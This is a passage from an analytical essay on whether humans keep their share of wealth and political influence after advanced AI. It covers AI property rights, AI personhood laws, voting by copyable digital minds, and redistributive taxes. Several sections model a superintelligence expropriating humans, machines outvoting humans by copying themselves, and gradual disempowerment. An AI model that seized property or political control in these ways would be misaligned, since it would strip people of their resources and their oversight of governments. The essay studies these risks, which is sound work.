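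The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokees took up modern farming and adopted a government like that of the United States. Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties anyway and sent the Cherokees to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and fight on.

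He may be right about the cost, but the Cherokees still lost their land. White Americans kept secure property rights among themselves, so a rule that excluded one group proved workable. Even Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational though not necessarily just, would have left the owners with about 10% of what they had.

Assadi accepts that the British settlement of Tasmania came closest to total expropriation. The Tasmanians had been cut off for about 12,000 years, had lost much of their technology, and had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. He concludes that robbery is most likely when two very unequal societies meet suddenly, without a shared legal system. Humans and machines would have shared one from the start. Assadi compares machines to Amazon and humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who can't understand Amazon's methods but is safe from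 it. But the ice-cream seller is also protected by a government stronger than Amazon.

### A model of a greedy superintelligence

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would stop a machine that cares nothing for humans from taking what they own. In his example, the machine makes paperclips and humans own the zinc it needs. If a government can punish theft, and humans lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the machine buys the zinc. Thompson then removes the government's power and considers three worse situations.

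In the first case, several equally strong machines each control a territory, and humans can move some of their zinc production to a rival. In the second, one machine controls everything and humans can't leave, but the machine will be there to collect in future. In the third, the machine has only one chance to deal with them.

The first two situations lead to the same condition. Let S be what the machine gets by taking everything now, s what it gets in each later period if it does, and T what it gets in every period if it takes only part. S is greater than T, and T is greater than s, because humans who lose everything move away or produce less. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the machine gives to the next period relative to this one. Restraint is worth T/(1 − δ) in total, and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The machine holds back if:

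δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, it holds back when δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects machines to be patient enough, because they don't have to die.

In the third situation, humans produce only enough to live on, so there is little to steal. If the machine wants more, it must pay in advance, which it does if β ≥ I/E. Here β is the weight it gives to goods that arrive later, I is what it gets by ignoring humans, and E is its gain from trade.

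| Situation | If the machine is patient enough | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rival machines | It takes a little each period | It takes everything once, and humans move production to a rival that takes less |
| One machine with a lasting stake | It taxes humans each period | It takes everything, then whatever humans produce later |
| One machine with a single chance | It pays in advance and trades | It ignores humans, who live at subsistence |

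Thompson says human welfare worsens at each step, because humans lose first the power to punish, then the chance to leave, and finally the protection of a ruler who wants to tax them again. If the machine is impatient, moving from rivals to a monopolist is clearly worse for humans, since they can't escape further theft. If it is patient, humans lose the same amount in both cases in the model. In the last situation, trade gives humans their best payoff, as it did when they could punish theft. The order is therefore more Thompson's judgement than a result of the model.

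He also changes the machine's preferences between the cases. With rivals or a monopolist, the machine gains less from trade than from robbing humans who have already cut production, but in the last case it gains more from trade. With its earlier preferences, it would rob even humans who produced only for subsistence, and would never pay in advance.

The bigger difficulty is that Thompson's model assumes humans still produce something. He thinks they might, because a superintelligence would have better things to do than mine zinc. But the superintelligence wouldn't need human miners if it could build a simpler machine that did the job for less than a human needs to live on. People who live only off what they own can't threaten to stop working. If machines run their mine, taking it doesn't reduce its output, so s equals S. The machine then gets S in every period by stealing and only T by holding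 back, so it steals however patient it is.

Thompson briefly considers a machine that needs nothing from humans. He thinks that it would have little reason to steal and that humans might pay it to limit harm such as pollution. But the machine might still want their land or minerals, and humans can pay it only with property it can't take.

### Keeping something and keeping a share

A machine that taxes humans instead of robbing them may still end up with nearly everything. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth, everyone earns 5% a year and reinvests it, and the machine takes 2% of human wealth each year. Human wealth still grows by 3% a year and is about 20 times larger after a century, but the human share of all wealth falls to half in about 34 years and to 13% in a hundred.

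Human values' share of influence can also fall without anyone taking human property. Assadi expects machines to control most property eventually, because they will earn more than humans and invest their earnings. His proposal makes this more likely than Christiano's model does, because machines would own themselves and keep their wages instead of earning them for human owners.

Suppose humans begin with 99 of 100 units of wealth, machines' wages make up 70% of all income, and everyone saves the same fraction of income. At first, humans receive 99% of the other 30%, or 29.7% of income, so they add to their wealth more slowly than machines do. By the time total wealth has grown tenfold, humans have about 198 units, twice what they started with, but their share has fallen to 20%. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the term "peaceful human disempowerment" for a nonviolent decline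 like this.

Machines that chose to give their wages to humans would slow or prevent the fall. Assadi thinks companies would train them to do so, since otherwise no company could recover the cost of building them. Filan had suggested that rights for machines might amount to a pause in AI development, but Assadi answered that they would cause one only if alignment proved hard. As a compromise, a company could keep a stake of less than 100% in each machine's earnings. But Assadi expects later generations of machines to drift away from the values of the first ones, and he wants property rights in place for when that happens. If he is right, those rights would protect human owners from robbery, but the machines would stop giving them their wages.

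### What the law says now

The law currently treats AI systems as property, not owners. They belong to the people who own them or the companies that make them, as Salib says in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). Several American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood, the status that lets a corporation own things and sue. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

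Tennessee has since joined them. Its legislature passed a bill in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The same site's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts Tennessee among four states with such bans and describes all four laws as broadly preventing AI from holding rights.

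Some newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AIs from owning property, marrying or holding corporate office, according to AI Frontiers. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient. A separate Missouri bill, *HB 2286*, would forbid government bodies to recognise AI, plants, weather or bodies of water as legal persons. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it would take effect on 1 November 2026 and leave existing corporations' status unchanged.

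These laws determine who owns property, but a company that humans legally own could still serve the aims of the AI that runs it. The laws also remove the premise of Assadi's argument, because a machine that can't own anything has no property to protect.

Granting rights wouldn't be enough if machines expected humans to withdraw them. A reader of *Beyond Control*, a post on the strategic case for AI rights, asked what would stop humans from passing a law to confiscate machines' wealth. Another reader replied that in Salib and Goldstein's model, continued trade eventually becomes worth more to humans than confiscation. Machines with votes might also block such a law. Humans who respected machines' property might still tax their capital.

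Assadi guesses that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement is 5–10% if machines have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. If the risks are 7.5% and 15%, and humans who denied machines rights would keep 99% of all influence if they avoided disaster, their expected share would be about 84%. Granting rights would raise that share only if humans then kept more than about 91% after avoiding disaster. Assadi expects them to keep much less than that, but he also expects machines to control most property whether or not they have rights. If he is right, granting rights would halve the risk of disaster, and humans would lose little influence that they would otherwise have kept.

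## Who would be represented, and would governments still answer to people?

Humans own their wealth under laws that a government can change. A tax, a new rule about who may hold land, or an order telling the police whom to protect could shift more influence in a year than saving does in a century. The argument for stable shares therefore rests on the premise that influence over governments depends on either the number of humans or the wealth they hold. If it depended instead on the number of machines, or on how much the state needed them, people could lose influence through politics even if they had saved enough to keep their share of wealth.

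The premise would fail most obviously if machines could vote, but it might also fail in a country where only humans vote.

### One vote per mind

Suppose every mind had one vote. In a world of 8 billion humans and 80 billion machines, humans would have about 9% of the votes, however much they owned. Vote shares could also change very quickly, because software is easy to copy. A population of 80 million machines would start with 1% of the vote. If it doubled every month, it would have half the vote in less than seven months and 91% after ten.

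Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider machines that might have conscious experiences and desires and make their own decisions. They point out that population changes that would take humans several centuries could take such minds a fraction of a human lifetime. If machines became an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over welfare payments and property rules.

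A party could also buy votes by paying to run machine minds loyal to it. In a country with 50 million voters, if running each mind on election day cost $2, the party could outvote everybody else for a little over $100 million.

The extra voters could be aligned AIs that belong to one billionaire. Their votes would then serve a human's values, so the human share of influence might not fall at all, but everyone else would still lose their say.

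In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

### Limits on copying

The voting rule could require anyone who copies themselves to share their vote with the copies. A voter who made 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so nobody could gain votes by copying. This works well for duplicates of a person, but a company that builds a mind from scratch has no vote to share with it. If such minds get no votes, political power stays with humans and their copies, however many machines there are. If each new design gets one vote, companies have a reason to keep making slightly different designs, and somebody has to decide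 how different two minds must be to count separately.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider limits on reproduction. They imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict this, since a few careless parents could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. Parents might have to set aside enough money in advance to support each child, or apply for a permit under a quota. They argue that if people would accept such rules for themselves, similar rules for machines may be acceptable too.

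This argument is meant to be compatible with two principles of non-discrimination. Under these principles, two beings that function the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on a computer or they came into existence in different ways. But equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a state might give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds with a different origin, because otherwise people would have a reason to produce them.

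A government enforcing a quota would have to know how many minds were running on privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman propose using a digital mind as an inspector, with published code that anyone could check. It would have full access to a computer, report any crime it found and then erase its memory of everything else. They concede that cryptography might still make some things easier to hide.

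Competition between countries makes limits harder to keep. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) warns that countries that protect digital workers from exploitation might lose out to countries that don't. A country that limits its number of machine minds would face the same problem, because it would also be limiting its workforce. It could instead let machines work without letting them vote, but then it would have to justify excluding them.

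Alternatively, people could let the machines vote and try to make sure they vote to protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to protect humans and would design their successors to want the same. This protection would be only as reliable as the methods for giving machines their values, and it would weaken if those values drifted between generations.

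Some readers may also find it sinister to manufacture voters who consent to their own position. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a machine some preferences, since there is no natural default. They also think a mild preference for looking after humans need not cause the inner conflict that it might in a genetically engineered child. But they don't treat consent as enough, and warn that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass.

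None of these proposals is meant to keep the human share at 99%. Shulman and Bostrom are attracted to a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of all resources and the rest goes to digital minds, which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently. Someone who wanted to maximize total well-being would get 99.99% of what they wanted. Ordinary humans might find the result at least 90% as good as having everything, because the economy would be so large. The later paper suggests that present-day humanity might control about 10% of natural resources and wealth. It makes a stronger case for giving each person at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, which adds up to 0.0008% for 8 billion people.

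### Do machines have a claim to representation?

The moral case for including machines starts from the possibility that some will have interests of their own. If a machine can suffer or have its plans ruined, a government that ignores it may wrong it. Shulman and Bostrom note that people once justified oppressing other humans with arguments for favouring their own kind, and they ask whether human privilege would resemble racial supremacy. Digital minds might also need resources more urgently. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, giving it to them would provide 120 months of life instead of one.

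People who want to keep power in human hands could argue that communities may favour their own members. Governments already spend far more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom think this argument would also justify favouring some machines, since people might have closer ties to a machine that advises or assists them than to a stranger on another continent. Some theories base political rights on the bargain that parties would strike, given their power. These theories could justify a large human share of power while humans are strong, but would justify a smaller one as machines grow stronger.

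Humans might do better to ask for protection as a minority. Shulman and Bostrom observe that societies already support groups with expensive needs, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

The post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the paper it criticizes conflates two reasons why machines' interests might outweigh humans'. One machine might benefit more from a resource than any human could, or there might be very many machines. The difference matters for voting, because a mind capable of immense happiness still casts only one vote. Most of the paper's arguments about intense pleasure and preferences that take few resources to satisfy therefore support a claim on resources better than a claim to political control.

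*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* calls the later list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if it were updating a declaration of human rights for a world where the old categories no longer apply. "One vote per mind" has this problem, because it isn't clear how many voters some programs would be. One program might run as a single process before the polls open, as ten thousand while they are open, and as one again after they close. Another might think a thousand times as fast as a person.

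Another argument for excluding some machines doesn't rely on favouring humans. Elections are supposed to make governments answer to people with separate interests and opinions. A mind built to support its maker's cause adds no separate opinion, so giving it a vote gives its maker an extra one. This wouldn't justify excluding a machine with interests of its own, but nobody knows how to identify such machines reliably. Bostrom and Shulman say it isn't obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree. Several American states already refuse AI legal personhood, so human-only electorates will probably last for some time.

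### When only humans vote

Governments have had reasons besides voting to look after their people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have also depended on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocracies needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Most of what governments do also relies on people voluntarily paying taxes and obeying laws.

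Machines could remove governments' reasons for answering to people one at a time. If machines did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from their work. They could also staff the police and the army. Human soldiers restrain a government because they can overthrow it, stand aside while others do, or refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that always obeyed orders would do none of this, and might detect plans for a protest before it began.

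Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, until the result was hard for anyone else to follow or challenge. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt such systems willingly, because the systems are faster than human officials and don't take bribes, and because a country that refuses them may fall behind its rivals. If some countries held back to preserve their citizens' influence, the states where people had the least say might become the most powerful.

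Suppose a government is thinking of cancelling elections and expects a strike in response that would halve the revenue it gets from people's work. If work supplies 70% of its revenue, it would lose 35% of the total. If work supplies 2%, it would lose 1%, which it might accept.

The example leaves out people who own machines. As long as humans own 99% of the machines, a tax on machine profits is mostly a tax on humans, so the government still needs human property. But it needs the owners' cooperation less than it would need workers' cooperation, because workers can strike, while a data centre can keep running after the government seizes it. Owners may be able to move their capital abroad, which gives them some power over the government that people who own nothing don't have.

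In *Automation and Repression* (2026), Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr model a state that represents the owners of capital and fears a workers' revolt. A worker who joins a revolt gives up the wage w, pays a cost c, and gets a benefit b if the revolt succeeds. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than (w + c)/b. Automation reduces wages relative to capital income, and b rises with capital income per worker. If w is 4, c is 1 and b is 10, workers revolt only if they think the chance of success is above 50%. If automation reduces w to 1 and raises b to 20, a chance above 10% is enough.

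The state can discourage revolt by taxing incomes to pay for public services that rebels would lose, or it can use repression. In the model, repression costs a fixed fraction of output, while the cost of keeping workers content rises with automation. If repression costs 15% of output, for example, the state would keep workers content when that costs 5%, but would switch to repression if automation raised the cost to 20%. Acemoglu and colleagues find that in the long run the economy tends towards repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners of capital eventually support a coup.

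A weak threat favours redistribution only because a small amount is enough to prevent a revolt. If machine police made revolt impossible, the owners in this model would have no reason to share anything. But the model assumes that workers own no capital and that the state serves only capital owners. A democracy in which most voters held shares might behave differently. Real governments have also responded differently to similar pressures. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared losing their jobs, while American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

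The winners in this model are human, so the human share need not fall.

### What oil states suggest

Drago and Laine (2025) make much of the same argument in *The Intelligence Curse* but put more emphasis on the people in power. They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, or because they can threaten those in power. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason and weaken the second. Kulveit and colleagues worry that influence could pass to systems that serve no human, whereas Drago and Laine expect powerful humans to hold it, at least for a while. That could be disastrous for nearly everyone even if humans as a whole kept their share of influence.

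The essay series is named after the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Many of them are *rentier states*, which get most of their income from resources such as oil and need little tax from their citizens. Drago and Laine mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, although an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Congo has also suffered long wars, so its minerals can't be the only cause of its poverty.

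Drago and Laine quote a more informative comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s. From 1995 to 2014, each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to, lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

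Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers face. An autocrat who fears a popular revolt may build a welfare state to prevent one. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people much against a government with advanced AI, which could spot most threats early. They add that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them later.

Democracies seem to cope better with oil wealth. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this. Norway has saved over $1.7 trillion from its oil, more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden cautions that other countries may struggle to copy this, because Norway had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy long before it found oil.

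Norway is also an incomplete test. Oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue, according to Drago and Laine, so the state still needs a productive population. It also needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army. Drago and Laine expect the AI version of the curse to be stronger because AI could replace soldiers, whom oil money can only pay, and because AI keeps improving while oil runs out. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In the average country in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in 2022. A rise towards 75%, the share of Saudi Arabia's revenue that comes from oil, would be a warning sign.

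One reader objected that AI isn't much like oil, because a company can't just own it and collect rent. Competitors keep trying to build something better or cheaper, so the company has to keep spending. This could well hold down AI companies' profits. But it gives governments less reason to care about their citizens than it might seem to, because the companies could spend the money on chips, power stations and more machines rather than on people.

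*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that writers on the far future have underestimated free markets combined with democratic governments that correct market failures. It compares these writers with Marx, who noticed real trends, such as downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and projected them forward. Wages in industrial countries later rose. But workers won much of their political power while employers and armies needed them, so the precedent is weaker for a future where they no longer do.

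### Could everyone have a good representative?

AI might also help people defend their interests. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic argued that aligned AI would make expert representation cheap, so everybody could have a tireless adviser that understood their interests in detail. People who saved enough could then expect to keep their share of influence, much as the strategy-stealing assumption predicts. States might gain power over their citizens, and some groups might spend more on bribes than others, but the critic expected each change to happen once and then stop. He acknowledged that the result might be extremely unequal.

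Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates among their possible remedies. A delegate could read every bill, notice a harmful clause and negotiate with other people's delegates. Bostrom and Shulman think that if voters could assess complicated issues with little effort, politicians would have more reason to solve problems and less reason to manage appearances. But most voters couldn't check for themselves that a delegate was honest. They might rely on experts they trusted, and feel more confident if AI systems checked by rival experts agreed.

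However, good advice doesn't give people bargaining power. A pensioner's delegate could tell her which minister to approach and what to say, but the minister can ignore her if the government needs neither her taxes nor her goodwill. Her vote helps only while elections still decide who governs.

A defender of the paper argued instead that competition takes place at many levels, and that even well-advised groups might find it hard to avoid a race to the bottom. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to replace their human soldiers. If both keep them, the people of each country get a payoff of 3. If both replace them, the people of each get 2, because they have lost some control over their governments. If only one country replaces them, its people get 4 and the other country's people get 1. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so each country's adviser correctly recommends replacing the soldiers,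 and both countries end up with 2 instead of 3.

They could escape by signing a treaty and having an AI enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman think AI will be especially useful for enforcing agreements, but are less sure how much it will help people reach them. They also warn that better cooperation within small groups can undermine cooperation in larger ones. For example, companies with excellent advisers might form a cartel and block the laws that would regulate it.

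Kulveit and colleagues are also unsure whether making governments more responsive, even through direct democracy, would serve people better in the long run. If AI-made culture has changed what people want, perfect delegates will turn those changed wants into law.

### Rules that only one side can use

Even a well-advised group may be unable to copy a rival that benefits from what Christiano called an obscure parliamentary rule. For example, the order in which a parliament votes can favor one group over another.

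Suppose a parliament has three equal blocs and must decide whether to ban companies run by machines, tax them or leave them alone. The first bloc prefers a ban, then a tax, then leaving them alone. The second prefers a tax, then leaving them alone, then a ban. The third prefers leaving them alone, then a ban, then a tax. Two blocs prefer a ban to a tax, two prefer a tax to leaving the companies alone, and two prefer leaving them alone to a ban.

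If the parliament votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left until last always wins, as long as members vote for the option they prefer each time. Whoever sets the order of votes therefore decides the law. The other blocs can't copy this advantage, because the parliament has only one agenda. Better advisers might help them vote tactically or strike a deal, but wouldn't give them control of the agenda.

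Christiano suggests that humans might replace such a parliament. To do so, they would have to agree on a new one and be strong enough to impose it, and an army of obedient machines could stop them.

For now, many of the rules favour humans, who wrote them and are the only voters. Some constitutions also make the rules hard to change. If an amendment needed two thirds of all votes, humans could block it as long as they had more than a third. They would soon lose this power if machines gained the vote and could copy themselves freely. A machine population that doubled every month would go from half of the vote to two thirds in a month.

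## What would redistribution have to achieve?

If shares of influence last and wages disappear, anyone who owns no capital at the start will have no share afterwards. According to the *Executive Summary* of the World Inequality Lab's 2026 report, the poorer half of people now own only 2% of the world's wealth, while the richest tenth own three quarters. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own over 6%. Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts their average wealth at almost €1 billion each, compared with about €6,500 for people in the poorer half.

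If humans held 99 units of wealth and machines held 1, the same division would give the richest tenth about 74 units and the poorer half 2. If the economy then grew a thousandfold and all shares stayed the same, the average person in the poorer half would have €6.5 million, and the average member of the richest 0.001% would have nearly €1 trillion. But people who started with no wealth would still have none, and Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

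The richest people's share of the world's wealth has also been growing. The top 0.001% held almost 4% in 1995 and 6% thirty years later, so the group's wealth grew about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than other people's. That is close to the gap between machines and people in the earlier model of saving. At that pace, the group would own half of everything in about two centuries. However, its members change, so the figures don't show that particular families gained this much. Figures from the bank UBS have the same limitation. According to Fortune (2026), UBS estimates that the combined wealth of people with $5 million to $100 million has grown by 8.7% a year since 2000, after inflation, but the number of such people has also been growing.

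### Why ownership might matter more

The blogger L Rudolf L argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that the rich can't easily turn money into results today, because they have to find talented people and persuade them to help. His example is Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX but fell far behind it. Rudolf says Blue Origin had much more money for most of that time, though a reader disputed this. If the best researcher were an AI, anyone with enough computers could run a copy.

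People without money would meanwhile lose most of the ways they now rise, such as founding companies or making discoveries. Rudolf thinks politics might be an exception, because people may want humans to do that job. At best, he expects something like a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change their position. (A modified version of his essay later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*.)

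In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel estimate how unequal incomes might become. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75.

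But people don't own the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house adds nothing to an economy of robots and data centres. They own only 1% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, while the richest 1% own 54%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more and earn higher returns, which would push the coefficient higher.

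Poor countries would have a similar problem. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones by giving their workers better equipment and methods. If labour no longer mattered, they would lose this way of catching up. Owning natural resources would help only a little, since they bring in about 5% of the world's income.

### Would human labour stay scarce?

Both essays assume that machines can replace people at nearly everything. But the economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that labour's share of income can fall to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task or keep multiplying forever. Investors will keep adding machines only if each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If machines lose 30% of their value a year because better ones replace them, and savers want a 3%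 return, a new machine has to earn 33% of its price every year, however many machines already exist. Albrecht thinks investors might stop adding machines while labour still receives 20% or 30% of income.

Fast obsolescence may be a weaker brake than he suggests. The progress that makes an old machine worthless also makes its replacement better or cheaper, so the economy's total capacity can keep growing even as owners write off old equipment. The blogger Zvi's more basic complaint, in *Dos Capital*, is that Trammell and Patel asked what happens after machines have fully replaced labour, so doubts about whether this will happen don't answer them.

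People might also keep paying for work because a human does it. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move towards goods and services whose value depends on the person providing them, much as 40% of American workers once moved from farms into factories and offices. In an interview with Patel, he calls this the "relational sector". It could support many people who own no capital, but the customers would have to be humans with money, or machines that cared who did the work. Payments between humans would at least keep the money among humans.

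Higher wages don't guarantee workers a larger share of income. If wages doubled while total income grew a hundredfold, a labour share of 60% would fall to 1.2%. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that wages could rise after full automation, since people would still gain from trading with machines that were better at some things than at others. It also allows that wages could fall to zero. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds that wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for the machines of the day. In either case, workers could save and buy capital, but their work alone wouldn't preserve their share.

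### Three different aims

Rudolf doubts that governments will make people much more equal. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large past fall in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or disease. But the World Inequality Lab finds that taxes and transfers reduce income gaps by more than 30% in Europe, North America and Oceania. Both can be true because a government can narrow gaps in yearly income after taxes and transfers without changing much about who owns what.

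Redistribution after automation could aim to support people's consumption, give everyone an initial stake, or correct later drift in the shares. A policy that achieves one of these aims may not help with the others.

Supporting consumption gets cheaper as the economy grows. Rudolf calculates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before giving 1% of it to foreigners could provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth. That would take only 16 years if their wealth doubled every year. Providing that much would be much harder now. The World Inequality Lab estimates that a global minimum tax on people with over $100 million or so could raise between 0.45% and 1.11% of world output, or roughly €70 to €170 a year for each person.

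A *universal basic income*, a regular cash payment to everyone, would support consumption, but someone who spent all of it would never add to their capital. Someone who saves it can acquire capital, and this creates new inequalities. Scott Alexander gives a deliberately extreme example in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If everybody receives $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in a year, a person who invests half the first payment has $25 million a year later. A neighbour who spent everything has only the next $50,000. People born centuries later would start even further behind.

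A government could give everyone a stake by transferring capital once. If a world government took 20% of everyone's wealth and divided it equally among them, the poorer half's share would rise from 2% to 11.6%, and their average wealth would rise from €6,500 to nearly €38,000. If Christiano is right that early shares persist, the transfer could matter for thousands of years. But if the poorer half then spent 2% of their wealth a year and everyone else spent 0.5%, the poorer half's share would fall back to 2% in about 125 years.

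A levy on existing wealth has the advantage that nobody can go back and save less. *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) explains that in standard theory the best tax on capital is zero before people have made any saving choices and 100% after they have made all of them. Real governments are always somewhere between those two points. If a government announced the levy in advance, people would spend or hide their wealth first, and after the levy they might expect another one. The government would also have to decide who counts as a person, because equal grants would reward copying, just as equal votes would.

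### The tax that would hold shares constant

A difference in saving makes shares drift for as long as it lasts, so correcting the drift takes a permanent tax. As in the earlier model of saving, human wealth H and machine wealth M both earn a return r. Let h be the human share, H/(H + M), and let ρ_h and ρ_m be the fractions of their wealth that humans and machines spend each year. The government now taxes machine wealth at a yearly rate τ and adds the money to human wealth. Then:

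dH/dt = (r − ρ_h)H + τM

dM/dt = (r − ρ_m − τ)M

The shares stay constant if both kinds of wealth grow at the same rate. Dividing the first equation by H and the second by M gives:

r − ρ_h + τM/H = r − ρ_m − τ

The return cancels out, which leaves τ(1 + M/H) = ρ_h − ρ_m. Since 1 + M/H is the same as 1/h:

τ = h(ρ_h − ρ_m)

If humans hold 99% of all wealth and spend 2% of theirs a year while machines spend 0.5% of theirs, keeping the human share constant would require transferring 0.99 × 1.5%, or about 1.5%, of machine wealth to humans each year. With a 5% return, that is about 30% of the machines' income.

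The tax works by slowing the machines' growth from 4.5% a year to about 3%. It hardly makes people any richer, because it raises only 0.015 units a year in a world with 100 units. If the government raised the rate from 1.485% to 1.5%, it could pay out the money as a basic income, people could spend it all, and the human share would still hold steady.

The same formula applies to rich and poor humans. To stop the richest 0.001% from pulling further ahead of everyone else at the recent pace, a tax would have to transfer about 1.3% of their wealth to other people each year.

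The required tax rate depends heavily on the assumption that people and machines earn the same return. If they don't, the tax has to offset the whole difference in growth. If machines earned 7% and people earned 5%, machines' wealth would grow 3.5 percentage points faster than people's instead of 1.5, so the rate would have to be about 3.5%. The rate would also have to rise if people responded to the tax by saving less. With equal returns, it would have to be about 2.5% if people's spending rose from 2% to 3% of their wealth.

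The tax also has to reach all the machines' wealth. If half of it went untaxed, that half would keep growing 1.5 percentage points a year faster than human wealth and would catch up with it in about 350 years, compared with 306 years if no machine wealth were taxed. Some machine wealth might be hard to recognise, because humans may own it on paper.

All this assumes the government wants to hold the human share steady. Machines that controlled the government, or persuaded voters to lower the rate, could restart the drift without breaking any law.

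### Could anyone collect it?

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They also argue that it would be harder to collect than today's capital taxes because capital could move more easily. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax. If she reinvests all her income in the other, she will have twice as much there after around a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return. Robot factories also wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, so owners could put them almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

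Governments can threaten tax havens. Trammell and Patel recall that in 2010 the United States made Switzerland abandon bank secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that didn't cooperate. But a haven that attracted much of the world's robotic capital might, unlike Switzerland, outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and perhaps threaten them militarily. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments watch for cheating and commit themselves to punishing it, though they call this hope tenuous. Zvi thinks the major powers could enforce a tax on Earth if they wanted to, but he can't see how anybody would tax the owner of a distant galaxy.

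Even a worldwide tax on capital income might hurt the people it was meant to help, because it would stop owners from avoiding the tax by moving their capital but couldn't make them save. Albrecht argues that savers who get too little after tax will spend their money instead of investing it. For example, if they insist on 4% after tax and governments take half of capital income, investments must earn 8% before tax. Firms then buy fewer machines, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages.

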